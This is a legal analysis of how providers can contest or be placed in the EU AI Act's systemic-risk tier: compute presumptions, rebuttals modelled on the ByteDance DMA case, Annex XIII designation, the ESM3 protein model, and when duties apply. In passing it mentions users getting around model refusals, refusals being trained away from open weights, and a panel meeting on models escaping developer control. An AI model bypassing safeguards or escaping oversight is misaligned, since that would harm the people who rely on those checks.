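
The European Commission expects a provider to submit whatever it knows at the time of notification about the model's capabilities, including actual or forecast benchmark results. A developer can forecast results with a scaling analysis, in which it trains several small versions of the model, measures how their scores improve with compute, and extends the trend to the full size.

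The Commission also "strongly" advises providers to describe anything else that affects a model's capabilities. Its examples include the architecture, the number of parameters and training examples, the selection and processing of data, the training techniques, the types of input and output, the tools the model will use, and its context length (the amount of text it can take in at once). These details help the Commission judge whether a forecast is realistic. For example, a model that scores modestly on its own may do much better with a search engine and a program for running code.

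Benchmarks are an awkward basis for a legal decision. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry response to the Commission's 2025 consultation, calls capability evaluations the best measure of a model, but concedes that benchmarks saturate, go out of date quickly and lack standard methods. Saturation is a particular problem for a rebuttal, because if nearly every recent model scores above 95% on a test, a provider cannot use that test to show how far its own model trails. The provider needs harder tests that separate the leading models from the rest, and enough of them to allay any suspicion that it chose only its model's weakest subjects.

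The provider bears the burden of proof, so it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. This rule appears in the Guidelines, while Article 52 only implies it by requiring the provider to "demonstrate" that the model poses no systemic risks.

### How the Commission decides

Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft of the decision, let it respond and give it access to the file. These rights come from Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Commission must give reasons for its final decision, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments.

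Access to the file could be contentious, because the legal test compares the model with its competitors. The Commission might rely on confidential test results from other companies' models. The provider would want to check those results, but its right of access is limited by the protection of other companies' business secrets.

The model is compared with the most advanced models at the time of notification. This disadvantages a provider that notifies before training and releases the model six months later. If the compute behind the leading models grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, it would more than double in those six months, so the new model would trail them by more at release than at notification.

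The European Commission's web text of Article 52 sets no deadline for deciding on a rebuttal. The Charter requires EU institutions to act within a "reasonable time", but the Guidelines give no indication of how long that is. A provider could therefore finish and release a model before it knows the outcome, and the safety duties continue in the meantime.

### Arguing that the model is not among the most advanced

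A provider can argue that its model does not match the capabilities of the most advanced models, despite the compute used to train it, or that it does match them but still poses no systemic risk.

A provider can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Act ties systemic risks to those capabilities, so a model without them cannot pose such risks. The Commission considers this argument appropriate when a provider has crossed the compute threshold but thinks the presumption is wrong for its model. The Commission will weigh the benchmark evidence against the training compute.

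The Commission reads Article 52(2) as letting a provider argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. This fits the wording slightly awkwardly, because the paragraph applies to a model that "meets the condition" of having them. The reading is sensible, though, because otherwise a provider could not challenge what the Act describes only as a presumption.

### Arguing that the model poses no systemic risk

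The risk argument follows the wording of Article 52(2) more closely but is much harder to win, because a provider would have to show that none of its model's risks meets the Act's definition of a systemic risk.

A developer probably could not rebut the presumption just by showing that its model has few users, because a single user can cause some serious harms and a provider can open a restricted model to the public overnight.

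The European Commission also will not exclude a model from the upper tier because its provider has reduced the risks through safety measures or plans to do so. In its view, such a model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and mitigating. The provider can use these measures to help meet its duties under Article 55.

That explanation is partly circular, because the dispute is about whether a well-protected model still poses systemic risks. A provider could also argue that safe behaviour produced by training is one of a model's "specific characteristics". The exclusion means that a developer gains nothing under Article 52 by making a powerful model safer.

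The exclusion has better justifications than the one the Commission gives. If safeguards took a model out of the tier, its provider would no longer have to test them, secure the model or report serious incidents, even though the exemption would depend on the safeguards continuing to work. Many safeguards are also easy to bypass or remove. Users find ways around a model's refusals, and anyone who has the parameters can train the refusals away. Requiring the provider to report any change to its safeguards would help, but the Commission would then depend on reports from a provider that no longer had to evaluate them.

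The exclusion is less convincing for dangerous abilities that a model never acquired. Suppose a developer removes advanced virology from the training data, and tests show the model knows little about the subject. Removing the data for safety looks like a mitigation, but it also changes what the model can do, and the Guidelines list data curation among the evidence on capabilities. The Commission should accept the removal as evidence for the capability argument, although it would rarely decide a case alone, because a model weak in virology could still be among the best at finding security flaws in software.

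### The standard of proof and the ByteDance case

For the capability argument, the Commission will ask whether the provider's arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. That phrase comes from Article 3(5) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), not from Article 52. The DMA is the EU law that places special duties on companies that control important online platforms ("gatekeepers"). The Guidelines' sentence on the burden of proof also comes almost word for word from the DMA, in recital 23.

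The DMA presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and offers the same platform service in at least three member states. The service must also have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU in each of the last three years. When it notifies the Commission, a company can argue that it is exceptionally not a gatekeeper despite meeting these thresholds. If its arguments manifestly call the presumption into question, the Commission may open a market investigation. Otherwise, the Commission can reject them without one.

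ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, filed such arguments on 3 July 2023. TikTok had 125 million users in the EU in 2022, but ByteDance argued that most of its market value came from China, that TikTok's users also used rival services, and that TikTok was smaller than Facebook and Instagram. The Commission rejected the arguments and designated ByteDance as a gatekeeper on 5 September, and ByteDance challenged the designation in court.

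In *ByteDance v Commission* (T-1077/23), the General Court (2024), the lower of the EU's two main courts, dismissed ByteDance's case. ByteDance had argued that it needed only to raise doubts about the presumption. The court found that the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" set a higher standard, under which a company must call the presumption into question "with a high degree of plausibility" but does not have to disprove it conclusively.

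When the court applied this standard, TikTok's smaller size did not help ByteDance, because TikTok was about half the size of Facebook and of Instagram and was growing quickly. ByteDance compared itself with Microsoft, which had filed arguments about its search engine Bing and its browser Edge. The court noted that Microsoft's data showed Bing to be 25 times smaller than Google Search and Edge ten times smaller than Chrome; ByteDance had submitted no comparable data.

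In court, ByteDance offered a new calculation that put TikTok's share at only 5% to 10% of the combined users of nine platforms. The court refused to consider it because ByteDance had not submitted it to the Commission. The court also upheld the Commission's decision to disregard general policy arguments, such as the claim that designation would burden a challenger to the established platforms.

The court found that the Commission had wrongly dismissed evidence about ByteDance's EU turnover and advertising as irrelevant. It also found that the Commission had concluded that ByteDance had its own "ecosystem" of connected services without first letting the company comment. The court did not annul the decision over these errors, because the Commission's other grounds were sufficient.

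### The appeal

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, whose Grand Chamber of senior judges heard the case on 12 May 2026. It is the first gatekeeper case to reach that court, according to The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe's top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026). Wolters Kluwer's *Take a big basket everyone looks small* reports that ByteDance accused the General Court of merging two legal tests into one that companies would find excessively difficult to meet. ByteDance believed its arguments only had to be supported by evidence and relevant to the presumption.

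On 15 October 2026, Advocate General Biondi proposed that the court dismiss the appeal. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, explains that Biondi kept the standard of a "high degree of plausibility" and described it as requiring arguments that are "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". But Biondi also considered that the Commission must open a market investigation when a company meets this standard, even though the DMA provides only that it "may" do so. The opinion does not cover every part of the appeal or bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

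Schrepel, who thinks the DMA makes it too easy for the Commission to prove its case, searched 1,061 judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" only in the ByteDance ruling. If the Commission applies the same standard to AI models, it will rely on a single precedent, which is still under appeal.

### How far the comparison holds

The two procedures share much of their wording, but they differ in ways that could affect the result.

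| Question | Digital Markets Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| When must the company present its arguments? | With its notification | With its notification |
| What must it show? | That, exceptionally, it is not a gatekeeper | That, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risks |
| Does the law require arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question? | Yes | No, only the Guidelines do |
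| What follows if the arguments meet the standard? | A market investigation | The model leaves the upper tier |
| Does the law set a time limit for the Commission? | Yes | No |

A provider whose rebuttal fails could argue in court that the Commission applied too strict a standard. The General Court derived its standard from "exceptionally" and "manifestly" together, but Article 52 of the AI Act contains only "exceptionally". According to Schrepel, Biondi called the General Court's use of "exceptionally" "unfortunate". If the Court of Justice also gives that word little weight, the case for applying the same standard to AI models weakens.

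However, the Commission's standard may be generous. Under the DMA, a company that manifestly calls the presumption into question gets only an investigation, which it can still lose. ByteDance told the court that in other cases the Commission had distinguished arguments that met this test from those that "clearly and comprehensively" showed that a company was not a gatekeeper. The AI Act has no investigation stage, so the Guidelines apply the DMA's test for opening an investigation to the final decision. Read literally, Article 52 requires the provider to "demonstrate" that the model poses no systemic risks, which sounds harder than calling a presumption into question. A provider that persuaded a court to ignore the Guidelines might therefore face a stricter test.

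The comparison with the DMA is weaker on evidence. A platform's number of users closely indicates whether businesses need it to reach customers, which is the DMA's main concern. Training compute is a looser proxy for a model's capabilities, so a provider with clear test results should have a better chance of rebutting the presumption than ByteDance had.

The ban on new evidence in court would probably carry over to Article 52, because both laws require a company to present its arguments "with its notification". However, the General Court also relied on the DMA's short deadlines and on a separate regulation about how to file, and Article 52 has no counterpart to either. A provider that held back its best evidence for court would still be taking a large risk. The court made an exception for points in a decision that the company had no chance to answer earlier.

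ByteDance's case may also help a provider that relies on the risk argument. The court rejected a reading of the DMA that would have made one of its presumptions impossible to rebut in practice. If neither safeguards nor a small number of users can count, a provider could say that the risk argument is also impossible to win in practice. The Commission would reply that providers can still rebut the presumption with the capability argument.

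### Two examples

If a developer plans a dense model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, the architecture formula gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer should first recheck this figure, because with the permitted 30% error the true total could be as low as 8.4 × 10^24. If better information brought the estimate below the threshold, the developer would not need a rebuttal.

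Suppose the figure is right. The developer trains five smaller versions, the largest with 10^24 FLOP, and forecasts that the full model will solve 40% to 50% of a broad set of hard reasoning and programming tasks, compared with 85% to 90% for the leading models. The full model would use about 2% of the compute that went into Grok 4. According to the rough estimate from Epoch AI's growth rates, a developer might need 2 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP today to match the leading model of a year ago. This model would use less than that, so it should be more than a year behind unless its developer has unusually efficient methods.

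This developer has a good case, though the Guidelines do not specify how far behind a model must be. The Commission would probably look hardest at the later stages of training. If the developer plans to use a lot of reinforcement learning, or to train the model on a leading model's answers, the forecast should cover those stages too, because they could raise the final scores well above what the small versions suggest.

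Another developer plans a model at 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twenty times the threshold and 40% of Grok 4's compute. The Commission will count the size of that excess against the developer. It would also want to know why a company would spend so much on a model it expected to be mediocre, and the company's budgets and investor presentations may well show that it expected a strong one.

The developer of the larger model might still rebut the presumption if the model had a narrow range of abilities, as a video generator does, but this would be hard to prove because such models lack standard benchmarks. The model might also perform poorly because its training run failed, but the developer would not know that when it notified the Commission. The developer would do better to prepare for the duties of Article 55 than to rely on a rebuttal.

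Grok 4 used about 42 times as much compute as the smaller model and 2.5 times as much as the larger one. A rough comparison with the figures from the ByteDance case puts the smaller model in a position more like Bing's and the larger one in a position more like TikTok's.

### After the Commission accepts a rebuttal

Article 52 covers the rejection of a provider's arguments but not their acceptance, so the rules on acceptance come from the Guidelines. The model leaves the upper tier when the provider learns that its arguments have been accepted, but the lower-tier duties still apply.

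The European Commission's decision will require the provider to notify it again if any of the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the provider learns that they will. The provider must also do so if its information turns out to have been substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision and return the model to the upper tier.

If the Commission accepts the forecast for the smaller model, but the finished model solves 75% of the tasks instead of 50%, the developer would have to notify the Commission again. It would probably also have to do so if it added a large round of reinforcement learning or gave the model powerful tools that it had not mentioned. The Guidelines do not define "substantial" or set a deadline for this second notification, so the safest course would be to follow the two-week limit for the first.

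If the Commission accepts a developer's rebuttal, it can still designate the model later under Annex XIII, for example because the model has become very widely used.

The public may never learn that a rebuttal succeeded. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, but it does not have to publish the arguments that providers file or its reasons for accepting or rejecting them. The Guidelines do not cite any actual rebuttals either, so a provider cannot use them to compare its case with an earlier decision.

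## Designation by the Commission and requests for reassessment

The Commission can also place a model in the upper tier by its own decision, which the AI Act calls designation. It can do this even if the provider never reported the model, or reported it and successfully argued that it did not belong in that tier.

### Two grounds for designation

Under Article 52(4), the Commission may designate a model if, by the criteria in Annex XIII, its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. This power is mainly useful for models below 10^25 FLOP, which the presumption does not cover. The decision changes the model's status, and the safety duties begin when the provider learns of the decision.

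Article 52(1) lets the Commission designate a model "presenting systemic risks of which it has not been notified". In its Guidelines, the Commission applies this power to providers that failed to notify it of a model with high-impact capabilities. That failure can also lead to a fine. Such a model was already in the upper tier, so the decision mostly confirms its status, and the duties date from when the model met the condition.

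The Commission's reading of Article 52(1) is narrower than the wording but probably right. The wording could also cover a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, whose developer had no reason to notify anyone, if the model was "presenting systemic risks" and the Commission had not heard about it. On that broader reading, the Commission could avoid the Annex XIII criteria altogether, and the provider would lose its right to request a reassessment, which Article 52(5) grants only after a designation under Article 52(4).

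A provider that failed to notify the Commission may also have lost its chance to rebut the presumption, because it must file its arguments "with its notification". The Guidelines do not state whether a late notification can still include them. The provider should at least be able to comment on a draft of the designation decision, as it can when the Commission plans to reject a rebuttal.

The European Commission's July 2026 implementing regulation sets out its procedures for evaluations and fines but does not cover designation or reassessment. The Commission therefore has no fixed deadline for either.

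### The criteria in Annex XIII

Annex XIII lists seven criteria but gives them no weights. Under Recital 111, the Commission's decision should rest on an overall assessment, so a model can qualify without scoring highly on every criterion.

The first three criteria, as Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces them, describe the model's size and training. The number of parameters is the easiest to measure, because the provider knows it exactly. But the annex does not specify whether to count all the parameters of a sparse model or only those it uses for each token.

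The next criterion is the "quality or size" of the training data. A provider can count tokens, but quality has no standard unit. Token counts are also hard to compare across types of data, since a token may be part of a word in one model and a single amino acid in another.

The Commission can assess training compute from a FLOP count or from a combination of estimated cost, training time and energy use. The combination is less precise but would help when a provider has not supplied a count.

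The annex's fourth criterion concerns the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences. These are easy to check, but the Commission is also supposed to consider "state of the art thresholds" for high-impact capabilities in each type, and the Guidelines do not set any.

The remaining criteria appear in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu. One covers benchmarks and other evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how easily it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use. The European Commission says in its FAQ that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation. Both are hard to quantify, and the same model may have a web browser in one product and no tools in another. The number of tasks also depends on how finely the evaluator divides them (translation from French and from German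 could be one task or two).

Reach is the only designation criterion with a numerical threshold. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The Digital Markets Act uses the same figure, but only as one of several conditions.

A provider can count the businesses with accounts on its own service. That count is of little use for an open model, because people can often download the model without registering. On a literal reading of the criterion, uploading a model to a repository with 10,000 European business accounts would make it "available" to all of them. That reading could cover almost any open model on a large repository. It would be more sensible to count only businesses that registered to use the model itself.

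Passing 10,000 business users meets only one criterion in the overall assessment. It does not automatically put a model in the upper tier, and the provider does not have to notify the Commission.

The last criterion is the number of registered end users. The annex sets no figure or period for this count and does not limit it to the EU, although it does limit the count of business users that way. A chatbot provider can count its accounts but may not know how many people use the model through other companies' products.

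The Commission could face a legal challenge if it designated a widely used model that lacked high-impact capabilities. Article 51(1)(b) allows designation for equivalent "capabilities or an impact", and recital 111 treats market reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. But Article 3(65) defines systemic risks as specific to high-impact capabilities, so the provider could argue that wide use alone cannot create a systemic risk. The Commission seems to have the better argument, because the words "or an impact" would add nothing if designation always required high-impact capabilities.

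The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published six external studies in October 2025 that could help with these measurements. One proposes a way to identify high-impact capabilities, and another examines reach. The studies do not bind the Commission, and it can also change the criteria by delegated act.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Commission can designate a model under Article 52(4) on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

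Governments, companies and members of the public can send evidence to the panel, but they cannot issue a qualified alert. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), any panel member can start preparing an alert without a request from the AI Office, but a majority of the whole panel, currently 31 members, must approve it. The panel's rules of procedure may allow a silence procedure, which normally treats members who do not object as agreeing.

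The panel may lack information about an unreleased model. With the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members, the member leading a task can ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider. The AI Office can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate.

The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to issue an alert only if it has reason to suspect that a model either poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51 for the upper tier. The alert must give the provider's point of contact, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

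Article 52(4) mentions only alerts about a concrete risk. If the panel suspected that a developer had secretly trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, its alert would fit better with the Commission's power under Article 52(1). This distinction should matter little, because the Commission can act on its own initiative using evidence from any alert.

The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers to request information, evaluate the model or require measures from the provider. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start when it receives the answer. It must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it acts. If it decides not to use any of these powers, it must close the alert.

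An alert usually leads to an investigation, after which the Commission may designate the model. The Commission can appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation without an open call for experts.

### The case of ESM3

ESM3 is a family of AI models for designing proteins, from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, its structure or keywords for its function, and the model fills in the rest. In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024), its developers reported using it to generate a new fluorescent protein. ESM3's training compute was about a tenth of the threshold for the upper tier, so the compute presumption does not apply.

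Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the Commission should designate ESM3. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. Small improvements at several steps can add up. As an illustration, an attacker with an even chance at each of seven independent steps would have about a 0.8% chance of completing them all. Raising the chance at four steps to 60% would double that to about 1.6%. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and that they did not test them experimentally. They also cite researchers who consider current biological tools unlikely to increase the real-world risk.

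The legal part of their argument relies on Annex XIII, which names biological sequences, and on recital 110, which lists lower barriers to weapons development among the systemic risks. A comparison with the annex gives a mixed picture:

| Annex XIII criterion | ESM3 |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 98 billion in the largest version, 1.4 billion in the open one |
| Training data | 771 billion unique tokens, drawn from 2.78 billion proteins |
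| Training compute | 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the largest version |
| Inputs and outputs | Protein sequence, structure and function |
| Benchmarks and abilities | Strong at protein design, but limited to biology |
| Business and end users | The provider can count accounts on its hosted service, but not everyone who obtains a copy |

Qureshi and colleagues attribute the figure of 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest version, but *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* gives it for the largest. EvolutionaryScale also lists a rounded 10^24 FLOP alongside the 98-billion-parameter model. The architecture formula supports the developers' account. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, would use about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP in one pass through all 771 billion tokens. It would need more than 15 passes to reach even 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's indicative figure for a general-purpose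 AI model.

This error weakens the case because it treats two different models as one. The open version is the easiest for an attacker to copy, but it is also the smallest. Qureshi and colleagues expect the larger versions to do better on hard tasks, but say these are available only through a service with safety filters. The Commission would have to show that a single version was both capable and accessible enough to justify a designation.

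The weakest step in the argument is the claim that ESM3 is a general-purpose AI model. Article 52(4) lets the Commission designate only general-purpose AI models, so a dangerous model that is not general-purpose remains outside the upper tier even if it closely fits the criteria in Annex XIII.

Some evidence supports the claim that ESM3 is a general-purpose model. It can generate proteins and predict their structure and function, and other companies can build it into their own software. Even its smallest version has more than a billion parameters, which recital 98 treats as a sign of generality. Annex XIII also suggests that lawmakers expected some general-purpose models to work with biological sequences, though they may have been thinking of a language model that could also read DNA.

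However, ESM3 does not generate language, images or video, so it does not meet the Commission's indicative criterion. The Commission describes that criterion as "not an absolute rule", but the Guidelines give several examples of specialised models that are out of scope, including one trained with 10^24 FLOP to model weather or physical systems. That model is out of scope because it can perform only a narrow set of tasks. ESM3's status therefore depends on whether several kinds of work on proteins count as "a wide range of distinct tasks" or as one specialised field.

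It seems more natural to read ESM3's field as specialised, since the model cannot be used for law, programming or translation. Qureshi and colleagues themselves conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. They suggest that the Commission interpret "generality" more broadly, designate the model and then revise the Guidelines, which would be quick but open to challenge in court. They also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission could designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, whether or not it is general-purpose. This would take longer but remove the legal doubt.

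Even if the Commission designated ESM3, this might have little effect on the open version. Biohub's web page *ESM3* links to downloadable weights on GitHub, and the Commission could not recall copies that people already have. If EvolutionaryScale placed ESM3 on the EU market when it released the model in 2024, the provider would probably also have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act may address part of the danger by regulating other models. A general-purpose model in the upper tier might help an amateur use ESM3 and interpret its results, and that model's provider must already assess the risk of biological misuse.

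### How reassessment works

A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Article 52(4) can request a reassessment no earlier than six months after the decision. The request must give reasons that are "objective, detailed and new" and have arisen since the designation. The Commission must take the request into account but can decline to reassess the model.

If the Commission designates a model on 1 February 2027, the provider can request a reassessment from 1 August. If the Commission then reassesses the model and decides on 1 November to keep the designation, the provider must wait until 1 May 2028 to ask again. The Act does not specify a new waiting period if the Commission declines to reassess, so the provider could apparently submit another request as soon as it had new reasons.

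Because a request for reassessment must give new reasons, a provider cannot use it to correct a mistake in the original decision. If the Commission misread a benchmark, for example, the provider would have to challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, normally within two months. A test that the provider could have run before the designation would probably not count as new either. A large fall in the number of users would count, and a new evaluation method that showed the model to be weaker than previously thought might too.

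A provider may also be able to change the facts behind its model's designation. The Commission does not accept safety measures as grounds for rebutting the presumption, but the Guidelines do not repeat that exclusion for reassessment. Annex XIII includes the tools a model can use and the number of its business users, so a provider could disconnect the model from powerful tools or restrict it to a few hundred customers and then request reassessment. The Commission would probably want to know how easily the provider could reverse the change.

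### Whether an overtaken model can leave the tier

If the Commission designated a model for its capabilities, the model can probably leave the upper tier once newer models have overtaken it, because the legal standard rises with the frontier. The release of much stronger models is an objective development that the provider could document in detail with benchmark results.

An earlier set of questions and answers by the European Commission supports this. The Commission wrote that the group of systemic-risk models may change with the state of the art and with "potential societal adaptation to increasingly advanced models". For example, a model's ability to find software flaws becomes less dangerous once companies have fixed the flaws it can find.

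The Commission could object that a model's dangerous abilities do not disappear when a competitor releases a better model. The objection is serious on safety grounds, particularly for biological weapons, but it fits poorly with a standard that moves with the frontier. If the Commission designated the model because of its reach, however, newer models would help the provider's case for reassessment only if customers switched to them.

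Providers have no equivalent procedure for a model that entered the tier through the compute presumption:

| How the model entered the upper tier | Way out that the Act or the Guidelines provide |
|---|---|
| Presumption above 10^25 FLOP | Arguments filed with the notification |
| Designation after a failure to notify, Article 52(1) | None specified |
| Designation under Annex XIII, Article 52(4) | Reassessment after six months |

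GPT-4 was among the most advanced models in 2023 and is now far behind the frontier, but its training compute, about twice the threshold, will never fall. A provider that notified the Commission of such a model when it was new could not have argued then that other models had overtaken it, and Article 52 gives the provider no later opportunity to do so.

An overtaken model may leave the tier automatically. Under Article 51(1)(a), a model belongs there if it "has" high-impact capabilities, and an old model may no longer have them. But the presumption in Article 51(2) would still apply, so a provider that stopped carrying out its safety duties on that basis might have to prove its case during an investigation and could be fined if it failed.

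A provider would be safer sending the Commission the evidence and asking it to confirm that the model is no longer in the tier. Article 52 does not forbid the Commission from agreeing, but does not require it to answer. A provider in this position is worse off than one whose model the Commission designated individually, even though the Commission may never have examined the first provider's model.

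Lawmakers may have expected updates to the threshold to solve this problem. The European Commission says it can update the threshold so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models". An increase from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would end the presumption for GPT-4 and every other model between the two figures, without their providers having to request it.

### The public list and the first designations

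Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Act sets no deadline for the first version, and there was no sign of a published list by early December 2026. The Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), issued just before its powers began, describes the duties for these models but does not name any or mention a list.

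The Commission has not announced any designations or qualified alerts. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, a page last updated on 5 November, reports that the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models escaping their developers' control, the difficulty of monitoring them and AI that improves itself. The page does not mention an alert. The panel could have issued one privately, because its transparency rules require it to publish opinions and recommendations but do not mention alerts.

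Mätzler reported that the AI Office sent extra questions to the providers of upper-tier models in August 2026, so the Office must already have a working idea of which models are in that tier.

Without a public list, companies that modify other developers' models have more trouble working out their own duties. If a company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the limit above which it becomes a provider depends on whether the original is a systemic-risk model. The limit is a hundred times higher for those models than for other general-purpose AI models. The company therefore has to find out how the original is classified, and for now it may have to ask the developer.

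## What a developer owes while a dispute is pending

A developer that contests its model's classification must carry out the safety duties of Article 55 while it waits for a decision. The European Commission writes in paragraph 41 of its Guidelines that filing arguments with a notification "does not suspend" the provider's obligations. The wait could be long, because Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision.

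Article 52 does not mention suspension, so this rule is the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and the Court of Justice could reject it.

### When the duties start and stop

The Guidelines give a start date for each way into the upper tier:

| Situation | When the Article 55 duties start | When they stop |
|---|---|---|
| The provider notifies and files no arguments | When the model meets the condition for the tier | No procedure specified |
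| The Commission rejects the provider's arguments | When the model meets the condition | They continue |
| The Commission accepts the provider's arguments | When the model meets the condition | When the provider learns of the acceptance |
| The Commission designates a model after a failure to notify | When the model met the condition, however long ago | No procedure specified |
| The Commission designates a model under Annex XIII | When the provider learns of the designation | If the Commission lifts the designation |
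| The provider requests reassessment of that designation | They are already running | They continue unless the Commission lifts the designation |

A provider that files arguments therefore owes the duties from the same day whether it wins or loses, and the outcome affects only whether those duties end.

The "condition" is having high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The European Commission's FAQ dates the duties from the day the model meets the compute threshold. These dates can differ: a model that matched the best models after 8 × 10^24 FLOP and continued training to 1.2 × 10^25 would have met the condition before it reached the threshold, although its provider would have had trouble knowing that.

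If a developer fails to notify the Commission about a model, a later designation has to apply retroactively, or the developer could postpone its duties by hiding the model. If a model crossed the threshold in April 2027 and the Commission found out and designated it in February 2028, the developer would have owed ten months of risk assessment, security and incident reporting that it had probably not carried out.

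Designation under Annex XIII is not retroactive, which is fair to a provider that had no reason to think its model was in the tier. But the provider gets no time to prepare. Two other EU laws do allow time. ByteDance had six months to comply after its designation under the Digital Markets Act, according to the EU General Court's *Order of the President of the General Court* (2024). Amazon had four months under the Digital Services Act, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Amazon Services Europe* (2024). A model provider's only warning would be the draft decision that the Commission should send it for comment.

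The Guidelines don't make clear when the duties start if the Commission accepts a provider's arguments and later reverses that decision. The model then "becomes" a systemic-risk model, which suggests that the duties start again on the day of the reversal. But the Commission also describes the reversal as turning the acceptance into a rejection, and after a rejection the duties date from when the model crossed the threshold. The later date makes sense if the provider has improved the model since the acceptance. If the provider won acceptance with misleading test results, the Commission would have good reason to insist on the earlier date.

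Neither Article 52(5) nor the Guidelines state what a provider owes while it waits for a reassessment, but the duties almost certainly continue. The European Commission's web text of Article 52(5) refers to whether a model can "still" be considered to present systemic risks and to a decision to "maintain" the designation, so the designation must remain in force in the meantime. If the Commission designated a model on 1 February and withdrew the designation on 1 November, the provider would therefore owe the duties for nine months. By analogy with an accepted rebuttal, the duties would end when the provider learned of the decision.

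### A dated example

The smaller model in the rebuttal examples needs 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose its developer trains it on 8,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation, which takes 44 days, and the Commission needs about six months to decide.

| Date in 2027 | Event | Consequence on the Commission's approach |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February | The developer reserves the chips | It must notify the Commission within two weeks |
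| 22 February | It notifies the Commission and files its arguments | The Commission starts to assess them |
| 1 March | Pre-training starts | The model's lifecycle begins |
| 6 April | The run passes 10^25 FLOP | Article 55 applies |
| 13 April | Pre-training ends | Article 55 continues to apply during later training |
| 1 June | The developer releases the model in the EU | The lower-tier duties apply as well |
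| 1 September | The developer learns of the Commission's decision | If accepted, Article 55 stops applying; if rejected, it continues |

The developer owes all four duties of Article 55 for 148 days, from 6 April to 1 September. If it has signed the Code of Practice, it must also confirm its safety framework by 22 March, four weeks after its notification. Lawyers who think the safety duties begin only at release would count only the three months from 1 June.

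A developer that plans an open-source release has more to do, because it also loses the open-source exemption during the dispute. If it is based outside the EU, for example, it would have to appoint a representative there, but would need one for only three months if it won.

If the developer ignores Article 55 until the rejection arrives and then needs until 1 December to comply, it will have been in breach for almost eight months on the Commission's approach. If its turnover is €300 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, which is 5% of that turnover.

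Article 101 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a developer only for intentional or negligent breaches. This developer would have trouble denying negligence, because its own notification put the compute above the threshold and the Guidelines already stated that filing arguments does not change its duties. It could reply that the Guidelines are not binding and that it read the Act differently. In competition cases, however, the EU courts have generally not excused a company from a fine because it misread the law.

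The European Commission could also fine the developer until December 2032. It has five years to impose a fine, and for a continuing breach that period starts only when the breach ends.

By December, the developer can also no longer meet some of the duties. It can still evaluate the model, but it cannot secure parameters stolen in May or promptly report an incident from June.

If the developer waits to comply and the Commission later accepts its arguments, the Guidelines imply that it was still in breach, since the model is "no longer" in the tier only from 1 September. But the developer would have a strong defence if it had argued that the model lacked high-impact capabilities. Once the Commission agrees that the presumption was wrong for this model, it is hard to see how the model ever met the condition.

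The Commission's timing fits better when a provider concedes that its model has high-impact capabilities but shows that it poses no systemic risk. That model did meet the condition, and it leaves the tier only because of the Commission's decision. Even then, the Commission would look odd fining a company for not assessing risks that the Commission had just agreed did not exist. A fine seems unlikely if the Commission accepts the provider's argument, but the developer has to decide whether to comply in April, before it knows whether it will win.

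### Whether Article 52(3) supports the rule

A provider could argue that its duties start only when the Commission rejects its arguments. Under Article 52(3), a model whose provider's arguments are rejected "shall be considered to be" a systemic-risk model. This wording suggests that the status results from the rejection, and it would add little if the model already had that status. Article 52(2) offers some support because it lets the provider argue that its model "should not be classified" as a systemic-risk model, which is natural wording if nobody has classified it yet.

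The provider could also point to the Digital Markets Act, the source of the Commission's standard of proof for rebuttals. ByteDance owed none of that law's gatekeeper duties while the Commission was considering its arguments. A provider might reasonably ask why the Commission adopted that law's strict standard but not its timing.

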